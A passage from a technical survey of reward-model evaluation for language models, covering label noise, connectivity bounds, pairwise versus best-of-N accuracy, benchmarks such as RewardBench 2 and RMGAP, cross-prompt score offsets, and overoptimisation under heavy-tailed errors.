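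With 40,000 training pairs, the Bradley–Terry networks did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The classifiers' performance fell less as the error rate rose towards 38%, and they did better overall. With just under 30% of the labels wrong, they also did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 pairs. These results are good evidence that the Bradley–Terry loss isn't essential, but weaker evidence that classifiers are better in general, because the judge was itself a model, the networks had three layers and the researchers tuned neither method. Skywork-Reward-V2 also did very well with the plain Bradley–Terry loss.

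This approach has little theoretical support. Sun and colleagues prove that a model which agrees with nearly all the noisy labels must also agree with most of the true order. For one choice of their constants, if the model matches 99.75% of the labels and annotators are right at least 97.3% of the time on almost every pair, the model is guaranteed to order about 75% of pairs correctly. Adding the two error rates gives a stronger guarantee, about 97%. Also, no model can match 99.75% of labels on pairs like A and B, where people split 55 to 45.

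### Large gaps and good connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues link the amount and kind of data directly to pairwise accuracy, measured against the true scores. Their central quantity is connectivity. Take any two scoring functions f and g that the reward model could represent, and write Δf and Δg for the score gaps they give to a pair. Connectivity is

$$\lambda=\min_{f,\,g}\;\frac{\text{average of }(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\text{ over training pairs}}{\text{average of }(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\text{ over test pairs}}$$

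(Their main definition has half this denominator.) If λ is close to zero, there are two scoring functions that hardly differ on the training pairs but differ a lot in use, and the data isn't enough to determine which is right. If the training and test pairs come from the same distribution, λ is 1.

For free scores, λ is proportional to the second-smallest eigenvalue of the comparison graph's Laplacian, which is zero exactly when the graph is disconnected. For linear models, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the training pairs' covariance matrix relative to the test pairs' covariance matrix. In the earlier example, 90% of the training pairs differed in the explanation and 10% in compensation. If the test pairs are split evenly, the ratios of training share to test share are 1.8 for the explanation and 0.2 for compensation, so λ is 0.2. On the same data, λ cannot be higher for a more flexible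 model, because the minimum runs over more functions, so if λ is low for a linear model, it will also be low for a larger one.

Their bound on accuracy holds with high probability:

$$\text{accuracy}\;\ge\;\max_{t>0}\left[\;\Pr\big(|\text{true gap}|\ge t\big)\;-\;\frac{D\cdot\text{Comp}}{t^2\,\lambda}\;\right]$$

The probability is the share of test pairs whose true scores are at least t apart. The fraction bounds the share of pairs on which the model misjudges the gap by t or more. Comp grows with the model's flexibility, meaning how well it could fit random labels, and falls as the number of comparisons rises. D is a constant. With a larger t, an error is less likely to flip a pair, but fewer pairs have gaps that large. The bound uses the t that gives the best result.

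The proof goes in four steps:

1. With enough data, the model's loss is close to the lowest possible, by an amount that Comp controls.
2. If scores are bounded, a nearly minimal loss means a small mean squared error of the gaps on the training pairs. (The constant here again worsens exponentially with the range of scores.)
3. Dividing by λ turns this into a bound on the mean squared error on test pairs.
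4. By Markov's inequality, the share of test pairs with an error of t or more is at most the mean squared error divided by t². A pair whose true gap exceeds the error keeps its order.

For the eight apologies, if the mean squared error of the gaps is 0.1, the best choice is t = 0.7. Of the 28 pairs, 24 (86%) have gaps at least that large, and subtracting 0.1/0.49 leaves a guaranteed accuracy of 65%. With a mean squared error of 0.01, the best t is 0.4 and the guarantee rises to 87%. Reducing the error tenfold takes ten times the connectivity or, since Comp typically falls like 1/√m, a hundred times as many comparisons. The linear bound of Zhu and colleagues needs only ten times as many, because its squared error falls like 1/m. The bound here needs more because it covers almost any kind of model.

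Pukdee and colleagues assume that the model can represent the true score exactly and that the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently given the prompt (chosen–rejected independence).

### Testing the bound

The researchers ran simulations with known true scores, using 16 items that each served as both a prompt and a possible response, and trained small neural networks on the comparisons. When they replaced the true scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, which made the smallest gap as large as possible, the networks reached much higher accuracy from little data. The advantage was greatest on the closest pairs and shrank as the data grew.

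To vary connectivity, they changed how good the rejected responses tended to be. They estimated connectivity by training two networks to agree on the training pairs while disagreeing elsewhere. The estimate was highest, at about 4, when the rejected responses were close to a random sample. It fell to 0.03 when nearly all of them were very bad, and to 0.006 when nearly all were very good. In both of these cases, the comparisons covered only a small part of the possible responses.

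Low connectivity was reliably associated with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not ensure good accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to the minimum in the definition of connectivity. Low connectivity means that the data cannot separate some pair of scoring functions, but that pair may not include the true one. Accuracy can also be poor on a well-connected dataset if the gaps are small. Choosing the rejected responses to raise connectivity improved accuracy only when the true gaps were large enough for the model to learn the order.

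A test on real data used a linear reward model trained on the fixed embeddings of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. Each of four preference datasets supplied 10,000 training pairs, and the test pairs always came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions.

| Training data | Average learned score gap | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
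| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF have large gaps but low connectivity to the test pairs, and both do worse than SHP, which has smaller gaps. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to subject matter, since those two datasets emphasise safety. UltraFeedback has larger gaps than SHP but less connectivity, and it performs best.

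This fits the theory, but four datasets are very few, and almost any account based on similarity of subject would also put UltraFeedback first. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity, yet its accuracy is no lower. The theorem also concerns gaps between true scores, while the table reports gaps between learned scores. A learned gap of 11 corresponds to a win probability of 99.998%, far more certainty than human judgements justify. UltraFeedback's connectivity should be about 1, because the training and test pairs come from the same dataset, but it is 0.0009. Estimating the smallest eigenvalue of a very large matrix from limited data may explain this, so the connectivity values are useful mainly for comparing datasets. Another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, labelled the test pairs, so the accuracies measure agreement with that model rather than with people.

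### These bounds concern the average pair

None of the bounds so far guarantees that the highest-scored candidate is the best one. They limit the average error over pairs, and most pairs do not include the best response. If the reward model scores A slightly more than 0.1 too low, B slightly more than 0.1 too high, and the other six apologies correctly, the mean squared error of the gaps is only about 0.006, but the shop sends B instead of A.

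More data does not necessarily fix this. Zhu and colleagues constructed a four-response case where the estimate converges in the sense of their bound, but the response with the highest estimated score falls short of the best one by at least 0.1 on average, regardless of the number of comparisons. In simulations of this case with 10 to 500 comparisons, the error over the training pairs shrank as predicted, but the response with the highest estimated score was still not a good one.

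Suppose C is the only apology that offers a discount code, and just one of the m training pairs differs in that feature. If the judge of that pair happened to prefer the response with the code, maximum likelihood gives the feature the largest weight allowed, and C may well rank first. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doesn't help if there is still only one such pair. The average error over the training pairs still goes to zero as m grows, because the misleading pair has a weight of only 1/m in the average.

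Some results do bound the loss from a wrong pick. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives such a bound for neural reward models, of order

$$m^{-\frac{\beta}{(d+2\beta)(3-2\alpha)}}$$

where α now lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when people's preferences are clearer. With β = 2 and 10 dimensions, halving the bound takes about two million times as much data when α is near 0, but only 128 times as much when it is near 1.

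Zhu and colleagues address this with a pessimistic method, which scores each response using the least favourable weights within the error bound around the estimate. In the example, a single comparison leaves the value of the discount code very uncertain, so C gets a low score and no longer wins. In their four-response case, the loss from a wrong pick then shrinks like 1/√m. The method requires training pairs that cover the features of the best response well, because it marks down an excellent response with unfamiliar features just as heavily as a bad one. It also needs an explicit error bound, which large neural networks don't provide, so in practice developers have to approximate it.

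## Does high pairwise accuracy mean that the best responses are picked?

A reward model that swaps only A and B returns the wrong apology, while one that swaps only the two worst, G and H, still returns A. Each model gets one pair wrong. If each repeats its mistake on every prompt, both have a pairwise accuracy of 96%, but the first has a top-1 accuracy of zero and the second has 100%.

Only the seven of the 28 pairs that contain the best response affect whether the model picks it. For a shortlist of two, only the 12 pairs that compare A or B with one of the other six matter, so swapping A and B doesn't change the shortlist. In general, when the model shortlists k of N candidates, k(N−k) of the N(N−1)/2 pairs matter. With 64 candidates and k = 1, that is 3% of them.

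### From pairs to picks

Accuracy on the pairs that contain the best response does limit how often the model can go wrong. Suppose the best of four responses wins each of its three comparisons with a probability of 95%. The chance that it loses at least one is at most 3 × 5% = 15%, so it ranks first at least 85% of the time. If e is the chance of losing any one comparison, then

$$\text{top-1 accuracy}\;\ge\;1-(N-1)\,e$$

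If a reward model prefers the best response to each alternative 95% of the time, the union bound sets a minimum for how often it ranks that response first, whether or not the errors are independent. The minimum is 65% with eight candidates and zero with 21 or more. Top-1 accuracy can't exceed 95%, because the best response has to win every comparison to rank first. Between these limits, accuracy is higher when the errors fall on the same prompts. With four candidates, for example, a best response that the model badly underrates may lose all three comparisons, but those three errors cause only one wrong pick.

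To get an actual figure, one has to assume something about the errors. The simplest assumption is that true quality and reward-model score both follow normal distributions, with a correlation ρ between them. For two random responses, the difference in quality and the difference in score then also have correlation ρ, and the model orders the pair correctly when the two differences have the same sign. The probability of that is

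$$\text{pairwise accuracy}=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

A correlation of ρ = 0.8 between the reward model's scores and true quality gives a pairwise accuracy of 79.5%. A response that scores s standard deviations above average has an expected quality only ρs standard deviations above average, so the top-scoring response is expected to be ρ times as far above average quality as the true best. Among 16 responses, the true best is on average 1.77 standard deviations above average quality, and the top-scoring response is 1.41 above it.

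| Pairwise accuracy | Correlation ρ | Expected quality of the pick from 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 1.04 |
| 79.5% | 0.80 | 1.41 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 1.68 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.77 |

At a correlation of 0.8, the model picks the true best of four responses about 65% of the time and the true best of 16 about 47% of the time (by numerical integration). Its picks from 16 still achieve 80% of the possible gain on average, and their average quality is higher than that of the second-best response (1.28).

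*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) used the same model of normal scores and noise to predict how well a reward model with a given accuracy should select responses. Most trained reward models roughly followed the predicted curve, but there were outliers, and some models with similar accuracy behaved quite differently as they chose from more candidates. The assumption that probably fails is that the noise is independent of the response. If a reward model overrates one style, such as long and confident answers, many of its highest-scoring responses will have that style, so its errors will be concentrated among the top scores, where the pick is made.

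### Benchmarks that test selection

Most older benchmarks consist of pairs. Three newer ones also test whether the model can pick one response out of several.

RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and about 70% of them are previously unpublished prompts from real users. The method for deciding which response is correct differs by domain. For factual questions, two language models had to agree on which responses contained errors. For instructions such as "answer without the letter u", a program checked the responses. In mathematics, the researchers took the majority answer of several models and then checked every example by hand. The three wrong responses are therefore wrong in a fairly clear sense, so this is a different task from finding the best of four good responses. Reward models did worse when the factual questions used only mistakes that models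 had made naturally than when they used errors that another model had made on request.

The "ties" domain in RewardBench 2 is closer to top-k selection. A prompt such as "Name a color of the rainbow" has several correct answers, and the reward model has to score every correct answer above every wrong one. The model gets further credit if the score gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

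*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from 3,197 real user prompts, covering 37 kinds of helpful response and 12 kinds of harmful request. Fourteen language models wrote the responses and GPT-4 scored them. The benchmark contains pairs and lists. Each list has one winner and at least two losers, and a reward model passes only if it prefers the winner to every loser. Three people who checked 200 pairs agreed with GPT-4's order on 75% of the helpfulness pairs and 78% of the harmlessness pairs, so some of the errors counted against a reward model are disagreements about the label.

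*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether a reward model adapts to what the user wants. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses in different styles, such as a terse legal definition of armed robbery and a chatty explanation of it for teenagers. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt that makes that response the right choice, then paraphrased the prompt twice. None of the four responses is bad, which makes the task harder than in RewardBench 2. Zhou and Li tested 24 combinations of a model and a way of getting scores from it.

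| Benchmark | Candidates | Highest selection score | Pairwise accuracy of the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 4 | 84.1% (Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B) | – |
| RMB, helpfulness | 3 or more | 70.5% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 83.8% |
| RMB, harmlessness | 3 or more | 68.2% (GPT-4o) | 81.4% |
| RMGAP | 4 | 49.3% (Qwen3-235B, ranking all four at once) | 69.8% |

The RMB scores are for models from 2024, and those for RewardBench 2 are from 2025. The reward model that averages 84.1% on RewardBench 2 scores 98.4% on telling on-topic from off-topic answers but only 66.3% on precise instructions.

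In the RMGAP results, the model with the highest pairwise accuracy, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, orders 69.97% of pairs correctly. Given only that figure and the union bound, its top-1 accuracy could be anything from 10% to 70%. It would be 34% if the model's errors were independent, and 47% if every response had normal noise of the same size and the three wrong answers were equally bad. Zhou and Li measured 49.16%. The errors are correlated to about the degree one would expect if each response received a single noisy score.

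Zhou and Li conclude that high pairwise accuracy does not necessarily lead to good selection. Accuracy does fall, from 70% on pairs to 49% when picking the best of four responses. But the two measures rank the 24 configurations almost the same way, with only four pairs of neighbours swapping places. One reason is that every pair in RMGAP contains the correct response, so the benchmark leaves out the pairs that don't matter for selection.

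RMB's pairs don't have this restriction, but the two rankings are nearly the same there too for the eight reward models that give each response a numerical score. Only one pair of neighbours swaps places on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. The clear exceptions are general language models acting as judges. On harmlessness, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the reward model ArmoRM both order about 66% of pairs correctly, but ArmoRM passes 50% of the lists and Gemini only 30%. Such a judge compares two responses at a time and has no fixed scores, so its verdicts on the same list can be inconsistent. Zhou and colleagues also mention that some judges gave neutral answers on harmful requests because of their own safety rules.

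Language-model judges can also rank the same responses differently when the prompt is reworded, a weakness that appears only when one tests several wordings. In RMGAP, Qwen3-235B and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B have nearly the same scores on both accuracy measures. But the Skywork model ranked the four responses identically for all three wordings of a prompt 58% of the time, while Qwen3-235B, which ranked all four at once, did so only 16% of the time. A developer who used the Qwen model to pick a response would often get a different one after a harmless change of wording.

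### Do these scores predict results in use?

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models to see whether those with higher scores on the RewardBench 2 benchmark also give better results in practice. Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak language model, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. Each reward model picked one response per prompt. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average result of its picks was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

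This is strong evidence, but the result depends on the model that generates the responses. Malik and colleagues also tried three stronger language models, but the tasks were so easy for them that too many of their 16 responses were correct for the choice to matter much. The 0.87 therefore applies to candidates that differ a lot in quality, and it can't be assumed to hold for the output of a model that rarely fails.

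It is also unclear whether the best-of-four format deserves the credit. For 17 of their reward models, Malik and colleagues list scores on several other benchmarks, including a set of human votes that Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, collected from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models. The figures in that list give the following rank correlations with the best-of-16 results:

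- 0.79 for RewardBench 2
- 0.73 for the original RewardBench, which consists of pairs
- 0.89 for pairwise accuracy on the human votes

The differences between these numbers mean little because there are so few models, and three of them are deliberately bad. But the results give no sign that a test on pairs predicts selection less well than a test of picking the best of several responses. *RM-Bench (2024)*, another benchmark of pairs, also reports that higher scores correlate with larger gains from best-of-N selection in coding and mathematics.

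Zhou and colleagues found some evidence in the other direction. They had reward models pick the best of five responses and judged the picks on three outside benchmarks. The list scores in RMB generally predicted these results better than the pair scores did, and the original RewardBench predicted them poorly.

Wen and colleagues compared the two formats under more controlled conditions. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different fractions of the labels flipped, then treated each in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies. For each of the 90 pairs, they measured how much of the gain from selecting responses with the true reward remained when they used the copy instead. For best-of-N selection, pairwise accuracy on the original RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the share of the gain that remained.

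They then built new test sets with five responses per prompt. The rank correlation with the outcome was 0.64 for accuracy on a single pair per prompt, 0.66 for accuracy on all pairs among the five, and 0.67 for a best-of-five test, so the format made almost no difference. Using more responses per prompt helped a little, even under a fixed budget of comparisons, though the benefit soon diminished.

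The subject of the test prompts mattered far more. Accuracy on mathematics pairs had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the outcome of selecting answers to mathematics prompts, compared with between 0.24 and 0.34 for accuracy on chat, coding or safety pairs. A developer who wants to pick good apologies should therefore prioritize testing on customer-service prompts over choosing whether to test on pairs or on picks.

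In these experiments, accuracy on test pairs with a middling chosen response and a poor rejected one predicted selection best. This is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic at the start of this section. If only pairs with the best response matter, accuracy on pairs with a top-ranked response should be the best predictor. Wen and colleagues suggest that best-of-N selection is a fairly mild form of optimisation, so how the model scores middling responses matters more. Alternatively, the responses in pairs near the top may be so close in quality that accuracy on those pairs is mostly noise.

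*Personalized RewardBench (2026)* reports much weaker correlations. It tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, and its rank correlation with best-of-N results is only 0.26. For two other personalised benchmarks, the correlation is 0.09. Best-of-N results seem to be harder to predict when the right answer depends on the user.

### Training is a different test from selection

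Studies disagree partly because researchers mean different things by results in use. Frick and colleagues looked at results after training. They had nine highly rated reward models each score 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and another, picked by a random rank, became the rejected one. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each of the nine datasets with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without using a reward model during training. Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models.

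Pairwise accuracy on human votes was the best predictor of how well the trained models did, with a correlation of about 0.8 at its highest. Frick and colleagues also used a separate set of problems with checkable answers, with 32 responses to each prompt, so they could compare pairwise accuracy directly with how well the reward model selected from the 32. Pairwise accuracy again better predicted the votes on the trained models. This is surprising because the reward model picked the chosen response in every training pair as the best of 16. But the rejected response was a random one from the same 16, so how the reward model ranked the lower responses also affected the training data.

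For these nine models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with *worse* results. Malik and colleagues found that older benchmarks also predict best-of-N results well, but their 17 models ranged from good to useless, and almost any sensible test can separate such models. The nine models here were all top-ranked and differ little in quality, so small differences in subject matter or style can decide their order. Four of the nine trained models also ended up slightly below the untrained Llama model in the votes, so a leading place on RewardBench at the time did not guarantee any improvement.

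A developer can use RewardBench 2 scores to choose a reward model for selecting responses, but they are a poor guide to choosing one for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained a language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method in which the language model learns to write responses that get high scores from a reward model. Reward models with RewardBench 2 scores anywhere between 49.8 and 68.5 led to nearly the same result, an average of 60 to 61 points on nine sets of tasks. The reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score, 72.9, was also the best at picking from 16 responses, but using it in PPO raised the language model's average only from 54.1 to 54.5. That reward model was built from a different language model than the one being trained, which Malik and colleagues identify as the main reason for such failures.

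### When the candidates answer different prompts

So far, all the candidates have answered the same prompt. But developers who filter training data often score responses to thousands of prompts, put them in one pool and keep the top 30%. Even perfect accuracy within every prompt does not ensure that this method keeps the best responses.

A reward model can order the responses to each prompt correctly and still make the worst possible selection from the whole pool. For example, one prompt might have two apologies for a late parcel, with true qualities of 3.5 and 3.0, and another might have two replies about a lost password, with true qualities of 2.5 and 1.0. The best two of the four are the apologies, with an average quality of 3.25. If the reward model scores everything about parcels 4 points too low but is otherwise accurate, it gives the apologies −0.5 and −1.0. It then keeps the two password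 replies, whose average quality is 1.75.

The pairwise loss depends only on score gaps within a prompt, so training on pairs doesn't determine each prompt's offset, the constant added to all its scores. Errors in this offset can't be detected from pairwise accuracy or best-of-N picks either.

In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured how much harm this does. They trained small reward models on HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated single responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The usual loss for ratings is the squared difference between score and rating. For a group of responses to one prompt, this loss splits into the error in the differences between the responses and the error in their average score. They trained one version with both parts, one in which each prompt's average rating came from another prompt, and one with only the error in the differences. Everything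 else was the same, including the random seeds.

The version without averages learned only from differences, much like a model trained on pairs. With 1.7 billion parameters, it had the highest pairwise accuracy on 1,123 new prompts, 0.761 against 0.753 for the version with correct averages. But when each model kept the top 30% of the pool, the responses it selected were rated 0.118 points lower on average than those selected by the version with correct averages (95% interval 0.072 to 0.160). The difference had the same sign for all five seeds. The pattern was the same with 0.6 billion parameters, where the difference was 0.095.

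A loss of 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 4 is small, but pairwise accuracy ranked the two models the wrong way round for this use. It ranked the versions correctly in a second experiment on pairs from HelpSteer2, a later dataset, where the version with correct averages had a higher pairwise accuracy (0.681 against 0.650) and its kept set was rated 0.060 points higher.

### The offset still contains information

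If the loss leaves the offset undetermined, the offset may be noise. One way to remove it is to have other language models write some reference responses to each prompt, then subtract the average score of those responses from every candidate's score. This doesn't change the order of the candidates within each prompt.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did this for six existing reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 12 reference responses for each of 378 HelpSteer prompts. Selection quality fell for all six, by 0.066 to 0.333 points. Before the subtraction, the kept responses had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, while a random selection would have averaged 2.83. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the largest drop and lost about three quarters of its advantage over random selection.

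Three of the six models had been trained only on pairs, so their offsets had no direct supervision, but they also got worse. This is probably because a reward model computes its scores from features that different prompts share. If it has learned from other pairs that offering compensation is worth 1 point, it will correctly give a higher average score to a prompt where every response offers compensation. The pairwise loss permits any offset, but the one that training produces usually reflects some of what the model has learned about good responses. Across the HelpSteer prompts, the average score that these models gave to a prompt's responses correlated with the average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58.

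These offsets are still far from ideal. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split each model's shortfall from a perfect selection into two parts. With the ideal number of responses kept from each prompt, better ordering within prompts would have gained at most 0.055 points. Better choices of how many responses to keep from each prompt would have gained 0.36 to 0.48 points. Nearly all the room for improvement in this kind of selection is therefore in those choices, which pairwise accuracy doesn't measure.

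How much the offset should matter also depends on the human ratings. In HelpSteer, differences between prompts account for 26% of the variation in human ratings. In HelpSteer2 that share is close to zero, but differences between prompts still account for 34% to 64% of the variation in the same six reward models' scores. On such data, a good part of the apparent difference in quality between prompts is not reflected in the human ratings. A fixed threshold may also not carry over from one dataset to another. A threshold that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% in the other half, but 46% to 60% in HelpSteer2, for five of the six reward models.

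It's not yet clear whether a better selection leads to a better language model. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained models on data filtered with and without the subtraction. The two filters kept quite different responses, but the verdicts from language-model judges showed no difference between the trained models. Those verdicts often changed when the two answers swapped places, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

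### Comparing responses across prompts

Ratings can fix the offset, and so can comparisons between responses to different prompts. If someone prefers an apology for a late parcel to a reply about a lost password, the loss depends on the difference between the two prompts' offsets, so training can adjust that difference. If the model could set every response's score independently, linking 10,000 separate prompts would take at least 9,999 such comparisons. A reward model with shared features should need fewer, because what it learns about one prompt's offset carries over to similar prompts.

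Sun and colleagues argue that comparing responses across prompts is better in general, not only for filtering a pool. Their convergence theorem doesn't require both responses to share a prompt, so they see no inherent advantage in the usual restriction to one prompt. A simple statistical argument supports them. Responses to different prompts can differ more in quality because some prompts get better answers overall. If 26% of the variation in quality lies between prompts, as in HelpSteer, the typical gap in a pair is about 16% wider when the pair spans two prompts. Wider gaps mean fewer wrong labels, though very lopsided comparisons add little information.

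It is unclear whether people can make such judgements. Which of two apologies is better is a clear question, but comparing an apology with instructions for resetting a password requires a common standard, such as how well each response does what its own prompt asked for. Two annotators may well use different standards, in which case the comparisons will still determine an offset, but it will reflect a mixture of those standards. None of this matters for choosing among the eight apologies, since they all share one prompt. A developer who only chooses among responses to the same prompt has little reason to pay for these harder comparisons.

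## What happens as the number of candidates grows?

A larger pool of candidates contains better responses, so there is more to gain from choosing well. But the highest score is also more likely to be an overestimate. A response ranks first partly because it is good and partly because of error that raises its score, and a large error of this kind is more likely to occur among more candidates. Whether a larger N helps depends on which effect grows faster.

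If quality and error follow independent normal distributions, a larger pool always helps. Take again a reward model whose scores correlate at 0.8 with true quality, so that its errors have a standard deviation of 0.75 when that of quality is 1. The averages are then:

| Candidates | Best quality in the pool | Highest score | Quality of the pick | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.29 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
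| 16 | 1.77 | 2.21 | 1.41 | 0.79 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 2.93 | 1.87 | 1.05 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.05 | 2.59 | 1.46 |

The overestimate triples between 4 and 1,000 candidates, but it is always 36% of the highest score. The other 64% is real quality, so a higher top score still means a better response. Each additional candidate adds less, however. Going from 16 to 64 candidates adds 0.46, and going from 64 to 1,000 adds only 0.72.

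### Light and heavy tails

Other error distributions can give a very different result. A response can reach a very high score by being good or by having a large error, and which is likelier depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Suppose half of all apologies are good (quality 1), half are bad (quality 0), and the reward model adds an independent error. To score 5, a good apology needs an error of 4 and a bad one an error of 5. The chance that an apology with a given score is good is then:

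| Error distribution | Score 2 | Score 5 | Score 20 | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 82% | 99% | almost 100% | 100% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 68% | 55% | 50% |

With normal errors, each extra unit makes an error rarer by a larger factor than the last, so a high score is strong evidence of quality. With Laplace errors, the factor stays the same, so the evidence stops getting stronger as scores rise. Student t errors have heavy tails, meaning extreme values are fairly common. An error of 20 is almost as likely as one of 19, so a score of 20 is little evidence of the apology's quality.

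*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that these three patterns hold generally when quality is bounded and the error is independent of it. As N grows, the expected quality of the pick approaches the maximum with normal errors, a plateau above the average with Laplace errors, and the average with heavy-tailed errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) covers unbounded quality, using all responses that score above a rising threshold. Their expected quality falls back to the average if the error has a heavy tail and quality a sufficiently lighter one, and grows without limit if the error has a light enough tail. The same holds for best-of-N, which is mathematically a mixture of such thresholds that rise with N.

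Quality may not start to decline until N is very large. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, the quality of the selected response fell before N reached 512 when errors had a Student t distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at 512, although in theory it must eventually fall. A higher correlation between score and quality delayed and softened the decline but did not prevent it.

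Pairwise accuracy can easily miss a reward model's errors among the responses it scores highest. The highest-scoring of N candidates comes from the top 1% of the score distribution with probability 1 − 0.99^N, which is 8% for 8 candidates, 47% for 64 and almost 100% for 1,000. But only 2% of random pairs contain a response from that top 1%.

All of this assumes that the reward model's error doesn't depend on the quality of the response. If a reward model scores good apologies precisely and bad ones erratically, the highest scores in a large pool will mostly belong to bad ones, because only their errors are large enough to produce such scores. Gui and colleagues prove that the selected response can then be worse than a random choice, even when the errors are normally distributed. In one simulated case where selection failed, the reward model's ranking accuracy was still 83%.

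This dependence probably matters more in practice than heavy tails do. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, gave to 16,000 texts written by a language model. The scores were roughly normal, which suggests that the errors have light tails too. Independent light-tailed errors can't cause a decline, so Kwa and colleagues think that errors that depend on quality explain the declines found in experiments.

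### Experiments on overoptimisation

Overoptimisation means that true quality falls while the reward model's score keeps rising. The best-known experiment on it is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs, and then selected responses with the smaller models. The gold model's score of the picks counted as their true quality. For best-of-N, the gain over a random response followed the curve

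$$\text{gain}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\log N-\tfrac{N-1}{N}}$$

where α and β depend on the reward model. The expression under the root is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of picks has moved from what the language model normally writes. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that value. Because d grows so slowly with N, the decline is slow. If the peak is at N = 100, the gain at N = 1,000 is still 92% of its maximum, and it reaches zero only at about 5 million candidates.

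Gao and colleagues also varied the number of training comparisons. More data gave better picks and less overoptimisation, but they found no clean rule for how α and β depend on it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, qualities are independent normal values with standard deviation σ, and whatever method one uses, the gain is at most

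$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pm)\}}$$

where K is the KL divergence, m the number of comparisons and p the share of responses that are suitable answers to a given prompt. The reason for the limit on data is simple. The m comparisons involve at most 2m responses, of which about 2pm suit the prompt. The data contains no information about any other response, so no method can expect to do better than the best of those 2pm. Once log N is well above log(2pm), further candidates add nothing to this limit. Data helps slowly too: with p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 40%.

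To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. As in most preference datasets, each response appeared in only one pair. The square-root-of-logarithm form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gain and fitted better than linear or square-root growth. The close fit is surprising because the theory leaves out the features that responses share, which real reward models learn from.

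Selecting from a large pool of answers usually still helps with recent reward models. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) used four reward models to pick from 8,192 answers by Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, on three sets of questions. On school mathematics, accuracy was 13.1% above that of a single answer with ArmoRM (7 billion parameters) but 5.6% below it with OASST (1.4 billion). OASST was the only one of the four that ever did worse than a single answer.

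Gui and colleagues tested four reward models on two sets of mathematics problems with up to 256 answers each. They found no statistically clear decline in the models' picks as the number of answers grew, as long as the models were given both question and answer. When they withheld the question, one reward model's picks were best with 4 answers and about 6 percentage points worse with 256. They also examined 65 combinations of task and reward model with 32 responses per prompt, using the checkable problems released by Frick and colleagues. Failures at the top of the score range were rare, and all were in code generation.

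An imperfect reward model can therefore produce patterns other than the familiar rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists four that the theory allows: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement.

### Is best-of-N the right rule?

Two theoretical papers give apparently opposite answers. Huang and colleagues assume that the reward model has a small mean squared error ε² on the responses that the language model writes, and they measure the expected quality of the pick. Their results also depend on coverage, C, which is large when the language model rarely writes the responses one hopes to find. If one particular response is the target and the language model writes it once in 50 attempts, C is 50. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the range of the scores, the loss from best-of-N compared with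 always returning the target is at most

$$\frac{C}{N}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

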